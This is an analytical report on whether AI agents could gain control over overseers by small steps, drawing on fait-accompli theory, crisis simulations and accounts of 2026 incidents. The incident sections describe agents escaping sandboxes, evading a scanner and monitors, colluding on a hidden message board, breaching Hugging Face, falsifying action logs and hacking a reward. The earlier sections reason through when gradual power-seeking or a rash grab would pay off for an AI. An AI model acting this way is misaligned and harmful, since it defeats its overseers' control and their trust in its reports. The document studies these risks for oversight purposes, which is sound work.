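The loss of territory is also unusually easy to notice. Ukraine could see that it had lost control of Crimea even while Russia denied that the soldiers were its own. When an army takes ground, its opponent loses it, whereas an AI agent can gain access to a file or an account without anyone else losing access, so the change can stay hidden. The nearest parallel among these cases is the fences that Russian troops moved at night in Georgia, although those left marks on the ground.

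Overseers are in a stronger position than most of these defenders were. The United States hesitated over Crimea because a response could have led to war with a nuclear power, whereas a company that removes an agent's permissions usually risks only delays and unhappy customers. But this advantage can disappear. Spain had a vast empire when the United States began to take Florida, and within a decade it was too weak to respond. The dissertation *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* models how a rising state decides whether to take territory while the balance of power is still shifting. Overseers would face a similar shift if their agents kept getting more capable and they came to depend on those agents for their work.

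## Whether a capable AI would advance by small steps

Maass derived five conditions that favour salami tactics between rival states: the defender would lose a lot by responding, the defender probably can't reverse the step, the aggressor loses little by taking it, the defender has little fear of further losses, and the aggressor expects further gains. If overseers come to depend on their agents, they meet the first condition. Applying these conditions to an AI is a matter of reasoning rather than evidence.

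### The five conditions between an AI and its overseers

An aggressor state has to work to make a response harmful to the defender. Maass expected it to threaten counter-retaliation and keep several ways of carrying out the threat. An AI agent may not have to do any of this, because its users make shutting it down more disruptive as they come to depend on it. A company that has just started using an agent to pay its suppliers can switch it off and lose an afternoon. Two years later, the clerks who used to do the job have left, other software relies on the agent's records, and switching it off means weeks of late payments. The condition that a response harms the defender therefore holds more strongly over time for a shutdown, but it hardly holds for a small response, such as taking away the agent's access to one folder.

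Whether overseers can undo a step depends on what the agent gained.

| What the agent gained | How overseers could take it back | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a file, account or tool | Withdraw the permission | Data it copied and changes it made |
| Trust, in the form of fewer checks | Restore the checks | Work that nobody checked in the meantime |
| Knowledge of how overseers respond | Delete its records or return to an older version | Anything that later versions can read about in public |
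| A job that people used to do | Hire or train people to do it again | Months of disruption |
| A copy of itself on outside computers | Find the copy and get the owner to delete it | Copies that nobody has found |

Overseers can delete much of what an agent has learned about them, which no government can do to a rival. This makes most of an AI's early steps easier to reverse than a land grab. Overseers might be unable to recover a copy of the AI outside their control, but an AI that could make such a copy would have less need for small steps afterwards.

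Small steps are easy for an agent, since it needs no troops and may need only one command. Maass noted that local helpers make such steps easier for states. An agent has plenty of helpers too, because an employee who wants a task finished sooner has a reason to ask for wider access on the agent's behalf. The main drawback of patience is that the agent has to put up with its present limits for longer.

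Overseers may also start out less afraid of further losses than states are. Leaders of rival states tend to overestimate each other's ambitions, partly because they attribute unwelcome acts to hostility instead of circumstances. When an AI agent exceeds its permissions, as some did in 2026, an engineer will probably first suspect a bug or a badly worded instruction, and may well be right.

On the other hand, overseers can partly inspect an AI's intentions. They can read the reasoning it writes before it acts, study its internal workings, and rerun the same situation many times with one detail changed. Nobody could rerun Russia's decision to take Crimea to see whether heavier sanctions would have deterred it. But researchers still find it hard to understand how these systems think, and the written reasoning may leave out what led the model to act. Models also sometimes recognise tests, so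 good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

A longer campaign also gives overseers more chances to see part of it. If they review one action in ten at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of seeing a one-off bad act, but an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one step in a campaign of twenty steps. They still have to recognise that step as a breach.

The most doubtful condition is that the agent expects further gains. A campaign of small steps makes sense only if the agent, or something with the same aims, will be there to take the later ones. States can expect to last for generations, but a developer may replace a model within a year or so, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. An agent could still plan ahead if it kept notes or expected its successor to want the same things. It would also have to want something beyond its current task, which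 a well-trained agent may not.

### A conflict that people would not recognise

Several of these conditions appear in an argument by Thane Ruthenis (2023) on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI. *Humanity vs. AGI Will Never Look Like "Humanity vs. AGI" to Humanity* considers how a conflict would unfold between humanity and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Ruthenis expected slow moves, none of which would unite people in response, rather than the war with an obvious enemy that people often picture.

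Signs of danger are usually ambiguous, and people who overreact look foolish. An AGI that was gathering power would always have a respectable explanation, stay useful to somebody, and make sure that shutting it down would do obvious harm. Ruthenis thought that people would be much more likely to act together if they were 99 per cent sure of a threat than if they were 90 per cent sure, and that only a very clumsy AGI would let a whole society become 99 per cent sure.

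Ruthenis also doubted that humans would respond as a group. An AGI could make itself attractive to particular companies, political movements or governments, which would then oppose drastic action against it. It would not have to be much smarter than a person. Developers already connect their systems to the internet and the economy, where an AGI could become profitable, gradually gain autonomy, and answer hostile lobbying with better lobbying. In this account, humans lose once the AGI's efforts to gain influence even slightly outweigh human efforts to reduce it, which could happen years before anyone noticed.

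A commenter on the post listed other things that make an AI hard to unplug, including speed, sturdy design, the ability to defend itself, and a tendency to spread. The commenter suspected that people's emotional attachment to AI systems might protect those systems as much as economic dependence does, and that developers competing for customers had a reason to encourage dependence.

The point about certainty applies mainly to drastic responses. A government would want to be very sure of the danger before it banned a technology that half its economy used. But in the earlier twenty-step campaign, the defender needed only 53 per cent suspicion to respond to the first step, and it needed no suspicion at all if responding burdened it little enough. An overseer who receives an odd request for access can refuse it without first convincing the rest of humanity.

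Disunity among humans can also make an AI's task harder. If any one of several developers, evaluators and governments can restrict the AI without the others' agreement, it has to stay below the lowest of their response thresholds. Humans might also have AI systems on their side. One commenter expected that there would be many such systems and that some would be unable to betray their users. Another replied that the most powerful systems would probably all be copies or variants of the same model, and would turn against people together.

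Ruthenis's argument is difficult to test because, if it is right, clear evidence of a campaign won't appear until it is too late. A lack of such evidence can therefore neither refute nor support the argument.

### How well models read an opponent

An AI advancing by small steps would have to judge accurately what people will tolerate. The main evidence on whether recent models can do this comes from *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of simulated nuclear crises that Kenneth Payne ran at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once.

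On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. The table compares the models' forecasts with what their opponents then did.

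| Model | Average error, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

The scale is too coarse to show how well the models could predict small steps. All eleven kinds of non-nuclear pressure, from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, lie between 3 and 100. If a model predicted a formal protest (3) and its opponent instead sent forces over the border (50), the forecast would still count as within 50 points. The forecasts are better evidence of whether a model could predict a large jump.

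Claude's play shows how early reliability can mislead an opponent. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500 points, 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents didn't adapt, although each could see a record of its last five turns. Payne interpreted the early reliability as a deliberate attempt to build trust.

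Forecasts failed badly when an opponent changed its habits. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini expected it to stay below the nuclear level on the nineteenth. But GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes, which one of the game's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. An AI that relied on its overseers' past tolerance to predict what would provoke a response could make a similar mistake if a public scandal suddenly made them stricter.

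Payne acknowledged that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory. A head of state in a crisis modelled on the early Cold War is also in a very different position from an AI agent dealing with the company that runs it.

### Reasons to hurry

Salami tactics require patience, and a model can lose patience when it faces a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against Claude and Gemini without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Its average action rose from 78 points to 200, while the averages for Claude and Gemini barely changed. The large change therefore occurred in only one model and isn't a general rule.

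The deadline may not have been the only cause, since Payne built deadlines into particular scenarios instead of adding them to otherwise identical games. In one of these scenarios, the models were told that defeat would destroy their regime, and in another that hesitating meant annihilation. In other scenarios, models often reasoned that they had to act before the balance of power shifted. But at least one model cited its instructions, which said the opportunity might not come again.

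The general argument for haste doesn't depend on these games. Suppose each step gains an AI 1 unit, and the AI has a probability s of still being in place for the next one. If nobody ever objects, the campaign is worth

1/(1 − s),

which is 10 units if s is 0.9 but only 2 if s is 0.5. The AI could instead try to take 20 units at once, with a 30 per cent chance of success and nothing if it fails. That gamble is worth 6 units on average. The AI does better with small steps if s is above about 83 per cent, and better with the gamble if s is lower.

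Frequent model replacement therefore discourages patient campaigns but encourages rash attempts. Overseers might welcome this while models are weak, since a rash attempt would probably fail and be easy to notice. The tradeoff becomes more dangerous as rash attempts become more likely to succeed. An AI that expected its successors to share its aims would have less reason to hurry, because replacement wouldn't end the campaign, while an AI that expected a rival to overtake it would have more reason to act quickly.

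A commenter on Ruthenis's post objected that an AI that could win at once would not need small steps, since hiding a conflict takes extra time and rules out many direct moves. The two disagree about how capable an AI must be before a direct attack becomes easier. The commenter thought the level of the most capable humans would be enough, whereas Ruthenis expected an AI at about that level to gain autonomy gradually.

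If the commenter is right about the incentive but too optimistic about the AI's chances, small steps suit an AI of middling ability, which can gain ground but would lose an open confrontation. The AI might become more capable than that during the campaign. Rákosi's party made most of its gains bit by bit but took the State Security Authority whole, and an AI could similarly take small steps until a large one looked likely to succeed. Overseers who watch only for small steps could then miss the large one.

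### Bargains and threats

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, proposed a general framework in which an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best option for staying within its limits. The appeal of going rogue depends on the chance of success, how much the AI wants the resulting power, and how much it dislikes the methods required and the consequences of failure. Overseers can make success less likely and cooperation more rewarding, for instance by offering the AI a deal.

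In the example above, an AI that values its gamble at 6 units should accept any certain offer worth more than 6. If it sees only a 50 per cent chance that its overseers will keep their promise, they have to offer more than 12. An AI has good reason to doubt such a promise, because its overseers could retrain it after the deal so that it no longer wanted what they had promised, and it probably couldn't take them to court.

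One commenter on Ruthenis's post suggested giving AIs collectively 2 to 10 per cent of the equity in the company that developed them, but only if later investigators with much better tools found that the AIs hadn't tried to work against humans. This delay protects the humans but requires more trust from the AI. If the humans paid first, an AI could take the money and continue its campaign. A steady stream of payments, as in Schwarz and Sonin's model, would reduce that risk. But if overseers gave the AI computing power or wider access instead of money, they might strengthen it and help it take the next step.

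A bargain might also be worse for people than it sounds. *What Would Power Seeking Misaligned AGI Actually Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AGI could explore many mutually useful relationships with humans before it chose hostility. Some would resemble domestication, with the AGI looking after people for what they could provide.

Payne's models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. This is weak evidence about bargaining, because they could not make binding agreements and the rules penalised the less aggressive side.

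Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), working at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, doubted that threats would work on a capable, self-preserving AI that had escaped human control. Deterrence requires an adversary that notices threats, weighs what it could lose and changes its behaviour. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they thought such an AI was unlikely to reason this way. Once it could copy itself and secure its own computers or energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even force might have little effect.

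Their argument doesn't distinguish an AI that ignores consequences, and so can't be influenced by threats, from one that weighs consequences but that nobody can harm enough to matter. A self-preserving AI seems to be the second kind, because it has something to lose, and overseers could still deter it before it escaped. An AI of the first kind would have no reason to keep its steps small. If an AI did move in small, careful steps, as Russia does in the account by Gannon and his co-authors, that would suggest deterrence was partly working.

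Generous and colleagues recommended preparing in case it fails. They proposed studying rogue AI on a computer cut off from all networks, keeping defensive plans out of AI training data, and setting up dedicated teams before an AI escapes.

### Losing ground without a campaign

People could lose just as much control through the drift that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, without any AI intending it, so small losses alone are weak evidence that an AI is deliberately taking control in small steps.

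A commenter on Ruthenis's post expected the change to resemble ordinary cultural change, happening openly and for mundane reasons. Another asked why people wouldn't simply train rival AIs that took nothing for themselves. The first replied that people have limited patience and would settle for slightly flawed systems that brought large benefits, so a small loss of control would keep compounding. The second expected something more like one limited loss of control, after which humans would remain in charge. The difference becomes large over time. If people lose 1 per cent of their remaining control each year, they have about 37 per cent after a century, whereas a single loss of 10 per cent leaves them with 90 per cent.

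Even an AI that deliberately seeks resources may not be hostile. One commenter argued that well-intentioned and badly intentioned AIs would take similar early steps, because money and access help with almost any goal. Another objected that a well-intentioned AI would often hold back, since gathering power causes friction with the people it wants to help.

Overseers could look for that difference by varying how strictly they enforce a rule without changing its wording. They could enforce it strictly in some randomly chosen teams and loosely in the others, then count how often agents try to exceed their permissions. An agent that respects the rule, or breaks it only by mistake, should try about equally often in both groups. An agent that takes whatever it can get away with should try more often where enforcement is loose, once it has learned which teams those are.

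## AI agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026 and how people responded

A test of that kind would give the clearest evidence about an agent's motives, but most of the evidence so far comes from incidents. In 2026, AI agents exceeded their permissions several times. An agent might do this to find out how people react, or to complete its task. Someone may also have misconfigured the system and left open a route they meant to close. A misconfiguration explains only how the agent was able to exceed its permissions, so it can accompany either motive.

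### A result posted in public

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an early case involving a model the company had built to work on its own for very long periods. The model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked for entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, should have made this impossible. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one searched for an hour until it found a way out.

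OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one that Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 produced.

On another occasion the same model tried to retrieve solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a scanner blocked it, it disguised what the scanner was looking for and continued. It said it was getting around the scanner in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning. Schelling's probes work because the intruder can deny them, so a model that announces what it is doing is poorly suited to probing. In both incidents the model seems to have pursued its task past the limits it was given, and in the contest its instructions also conflicted. It may also have forgotten some instructions, since OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering them during long sessions.

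OpenAI suspended internal access to the model, then trained it to retain instructions better, added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, and restored limited access. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one of the missed cases, the model had tried and failed, for no good reason, to log in to other employees' machines, which another overseer might have judged more serious.

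### Two months of warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first signs of the attack appeared in May.

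| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Left each other notes in a shared software store during training, and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed around 26 May, but agents were still using the store for messages a month later |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store during an ExploitGym run | Responders followed up an alert and traced it to the test; on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
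| 4–7 July | Put the store out of service through heavy use | Took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, fixed the flaws they knew of, and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and shut the agents out |
| 19–20 July | Gained extensive control of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, stopped the test and connected its agents to Hugging Face |
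| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the family of internal models that had driven the attack |

The internal team saw the forbidden internet access about 55 days before OpenAI stopped the test, and the June alert came 23 days before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. By 27 June, OpenAI's responders had found the improvised message board and knew that agents were using the store to reach other parts of the network. According to a lawsuit that California filed in November, OpenAI thought this was part of a test of hacking ability. People noticed the anomaly and had a reason to accept it, as with Challenger's O-rings.

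Maass's model attributes acquiescence mainly to the burden of responding, but stopping a single test run would have burdened OpenAI very little. The responders seem to have tolerated the step because they did not expect it to lead to anything worse. Their knowledge also did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response, who in early July still did not know about the message board or see why communication between the agents mattered.

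OpenAI intervened only after an outage, and then closed the routes it had found. The agents were back on the internet a day after the restart. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI finally traced the activity to its own agents through an alert about what they were doing inside its own network, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

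### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and six days at the company. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them shared a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

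Most of these agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI gave them more room to reason.

The agents soon worked out the answers to the test. But a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect an automated scorer that would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how this scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 were looking for the scorer's code or information about it, 89 for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 for credentials or shared infrastructure. The scorer was the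 main motive for about 60 of them. An AI system produced these counts, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely.

The agents had misjudged the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

Of the year's incidents, this one comes closest to an agent studying an overseer's response threshold, although the overseer was a program and partly imaginary. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their work and stopped running. Others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. One agent handed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. These agents built up knowledge across many separate runs despite starting each session without memories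 of the last, which suggests that a long campaign doesn't require memory between sessions.

The agents knew they were exceeding their limits. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did.

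Many agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions, and their reasoning about this concerned the scorer. At least 96 transcripts contain small successful tests. Agents often considered how to avoid automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. In one of the stronger examples, an agent thought about keeping a method off the board so that nobody would repair the flaw it relied on. Others gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent had been mapping what it could do and that it "wasn't trying to break things". This was a kind of probing, but it tested computer systems rather than how much people would tolerate.

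OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the internal model and found that attempts to explore forbidden parts of the environment had become more common as training went on. One agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its tools had no such function. It gave itself control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward for completing the task. Rewards like this make the same behaviour more likely. Schelling thought that each trespass a defender tolerates makes the next one easier. Training had the same effect here, although no agent planned a series of steps and no person decided to let one pass.

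### Misconfigured tests and the September escape

Other developers had comparable incidents. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model also broke out of a test environment and reached real systems. Misconfiguration is the best-supported explanation for the Anthropic breaches. If a hacking test accidentally gives an agent access to a real company's network, the agent can do serious damage while roughly following its instructions. This explanation doesn't settle whether the models recognised that their targets were real. Anthropic halted its external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it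 explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI's next known escape came on 20 September. An agent in a training run got past DNS filtering, which blocks connections to unapproved internet addresses, and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration error that gave the model limited internet access. Judging only from this act, the agent seems more likely to have been looking for help with a task than testing how anyone would react.

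Five days later OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. It also disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said agents could not "trivially exploit" any of these routes "while concealing their activity" from its monitors.

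### Evidence that could separate the explanations

An agent's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of its motives, and there is reason to think the Hugging Face agents reasoned candidly. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of falsifying their reasoning, which one of them doubted anyone was logging. The main weakness is that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the large volume of text, and copies of that model had made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The scarcity of reasoning about people is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that the agents were not deliberately probing human reactions.

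What agents do after people respond is harder to misread. Heavy traffic caused the July outage that made OpenAI intervene. Agents that had learned that heavy traffic leads to intervention would have kept their traffic down after the restart, but these agents sent more and more messages until 11 July. However, OpenAI had wiped the old message board, so the new agents may not have known about the outage. The internal model was trained while the earlier board existed, which may have taught it to look for such a board without teaching it why the old one ended.

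OpenAI also ran a new test after the attack and found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. This could be because the agents want to stay within their limits and now have clearer instructions, or because they misbehave only when they expect no supervision. Varying only how strictly the limits are enforced would distinguish between these explanations.

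According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced its behaviour. The terms that METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI included neither question. The first is more useful for detecting salami tactics, because an agent that was testing its overseers should go further once it finds them tolerant, whereas one focused on its task should stop when the task is done.

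Several of these incidents show agents learning what an automated check would let through, and OpenAI warned that a long-running model can learn what an approval system fails to catch. None shows an agent learning how far it could go before people responded. The agents had little chance to learn this, because people rarely intervened during the runs. The same model might pay more attention to human reviewers if they could keep it from finishing a task.

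### What moved people to act

OpenAI's threshold for responding appears to have fallen during the year. Agents reached the internet without permission in May, and the company did not stop the activity. In September an agent gained limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models within five days. An attack on another company, wide publicity and an outside investigation occurred between the two incidents, and any of these could explain the change. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence.

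Before the attack, OpenAI had continued the tests despite forbidden communication, forbidden internet access and a security alert, and stopped them only after an outage. So it was responding to visible disruption, although its red line concerned access. Its staff had also raised broader security concerns for years, including with the board, according to the Reuters reporting in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). These were mainly about spying and staff with too much access to internal documents. In August, after the attack, the company moved about a quarter of the engineers who ran its production systems to security work.

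The halts were short. Cyber tests stopped for two days in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that in August the company paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The length of the September pause is disputed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days by its own count, but California puts the pause at five days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The 11-day figure fits a pause that began on 20 September, when the agent escaped, and the five-day figure fits one that began around the announcement on 25 September.

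In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI acted before any public harm from the model, and shelving it was probably a greater sacrifice than a few days' pause. In November Inc. Russia (2026) mentioned reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had been delayed too, but OpenAI had not confirmed any connection with the incidents.

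Some of the changes outlasted the pauses. Training resumed in October without internet access. OpenAI has also been developing tools that can quickly stop one type of test or agent, which would give responders an option between letting a run continue and halting research. By October, Cross reported, OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day reviewing past activity and had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised acts by its agents.

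It is less certain that the repairs are enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported new weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its products' safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that the groups had not verified this.

Governments took longer to respond. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded information from OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. He asked the court to make OpenAI change how it tests models. According to Infobae, Bonta complained that the company had answered his demand with a 14-page letter about already public facts, without the documents he wanted. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says every large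 developer faces such risks. Two days after the suit, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that had apparently entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026). She had not yet decided whether to bring charges.

OpenAI has offered outside researchers more access. In a pilot programme, METR and three other research groups will be able to study its experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. One of the groups, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models are hiding unwanted behaviour or evading safeguards. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

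California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during internal tests and made only 27 of those cases public. If the figures are right, about two thirds of the incidents were not made public, so neither governments nor customers could respond to them.

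## How precisely red lines for AI can be drawn

California's figure of 80 incidents depends on what its lawyers count as losing control of an agent. Almost anyone would count an agent that breaks into another company's servers, but people could disagree about one that opens a folder outside its task. A precise red line would settle more of these cases beforehand. Such a line is easiest to draw where a sharp break already exists.

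### What makes a line hold

Schelling's example of such a break was California. In *The Art of Commitment*, he argued that the United States would have to defend the state because the country had no believable line to fall back on. If it let the Soviet Union have California, it could hardly persuade anyone that it would fight at the Mississippi, although he thought the river slightly more plausible than lines further west. A place is either part of the country or it isn't, and the oceans reinforce the difference. A bombing campaign in a limited European war could have crept towards Moscow without any sudden change at the Soviet border, but no local war abroad could have spilled over into California in that way.

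Schelling doubted that the United States could have made Greece or the Philippines look as much like home territory as California just by admitting them to the Union. But the country could move valuable things inside a boundary that already existed. An enemy might have risked attacking American missiles on ships at sea, whereas missiles in Massachusetts would have shared the protection of the homeland. Similarly, overseers of an AI agent can't treat every file as untouchable, but they can put the agent's activity logs and shutdown controls behind a single boundary that no agent has an ordinary reason to cross.

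In his work on Berlin and Cuba, Altman argued that a red line is especially vulnerable to faits accomplis if it is arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete. He treated each of these weaknesses as a kind of gray area.

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have had trouble with red lines that were arbitrary, imprecise, hard to monitor or incomplete. A limit on uranium enrichment is arbitrary if enriching slightly beyond it doesn't suddenly shorten the time a country needs to build a bomb. A ban on nuclear weapons is imprecise until somebody defines a weapon. India described the device it exploded in 1974 as peaceful, and in 1968 Israel's ambassador told American officials that a country had not "introduced" nuclear weapons if it had neither tested nor announced them. Inspectors may be able to detect a gas that escapes when a country separates plutonium, but a small uranium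 enrichment plant is much easier to hide. A ban on producing plutonium is incomplete if it still lets the country enrich uranium.

Experts can disagree about whether a red line was crossed even decades later. The researchers Christopher Way and Philipp Bleek each listed the countries that had tried to get nuclear weapons, and they disagree on whether Argentina, Australia, Egypt, Taiwan and Yugoslavia pursued a bomb or only explored the idea. A government that had drawn its red line at "pursuing" nuclear weapons would have had to make the same judgment at the time, with less information.

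Altman found that two thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, meaning an island awkwardly between two countries or a place where the border was unclear. The figure would be more informative if we also knew how much of all vulnerable territory was gray, but it fits his claim that aggressors look for places where they can gain ground without an obvious attack. Most aggressors seized land this way only once. Only about seven sets of repeated peacetime gains since 1918 resemble salami tactics, including Japan's against the Soviet Union in the 1930s and those between Ecuador and Peru over many decades. A gap in a red line can therefore be worth closing even if nobody is planning a series of steps.

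Clear wording does not prevent every violation of a red line. In his slides on faits accomplis, Altman called a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" and warned that China might seize islands in the Spratlys when bad weather had forced their garrisons to leave. No wording would prevent that, because the islands would be unguarded. An AI developer would have the same problem if its monitoring software failed over a weekend.

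Many natural breaks also come late. Brewer and Miller, in *A Redline for Iran?*, recall President Biden's promise that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon "on my watch" and his envoy's warning about nuclear advances that came "too close for comfort". Getting a weapon is a fairly definite event, but by then it may be too late to act. "Too close for comfort" could allow an earlier response, but nobody outside the American government, and perhaps nobody inside it, could tell where it began. Overseers of AI face the same choice between a clear line and an early one whenever the event everyone would recognise is also the one they most need to prevent.

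Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, raised the more basic objection that governments trying to stop an Iranian bomb had focused too much on tangible indicators and where to set the line, and too little on the goals that would give those indicators their meaning. The objection applies to AI too, since an agent with harmless aims could safely hold many permissions, while one with harmful aims might need only a few to be dangerous. But overseers still need lines, partly because they can check an agent's permissions in minutes and can't yet reliably establish its aims.

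Data on economic sanctions suggest that overseers could define a forbidden act precisely without committing themselves to one fixed penalty. Of the sanctions threats from 1971 to 2000 that Morgan, Bapat and Krustev collected, 74 per cent made a specific demand, but only 47 per cent specified the consequences. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often than the others, though this doesn't prove that the specific demands caused the success, because governments may be more specific when they care more.

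### Criteria proposed for AI

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by a group that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, distinguishes between unacceptable uses of AI by people and unacceptable behaviour by AI systems. A law against certain kinds of video surveillance restricts people, while a behavioural red line would forbid an AI agent from spying through a webcam even if doing so would help with a legitimate request.

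The group wanted such lines to meet three criteria. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable. Violations should be severe harms that society plainly regards as unacceptable. The line should also apply consistently across contexts, countries and periods. In addition, the group wanted the lines to be hard to comply with, so that developers would have to do more than filter a system's output.

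It then listed nine candidates without endorsing any of them as regulation. An AI system would not be allowed to copy itself, break into computers, help anyone develop weapons of mass destruction or physically attack people. It would also be barred from impersonating a human, defaming a real person, carrying out unauthorised surveillance, disclosing private information or discriminating. The group admitted that some of these fail its own test. Whether advice about a weapon is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently.

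If overseers draw red lines only around severe harms, an AI can do a great deal before it crosses one. To stop a gradual advance, they have to forbid early steps, such as an AI editing a single entry in its own activity log, and punish violations that are often harmless in themselves. When deciding which steps to forbid, it is probably better to consider how serious the harm would be if the act became normal than how much harm a single act does.

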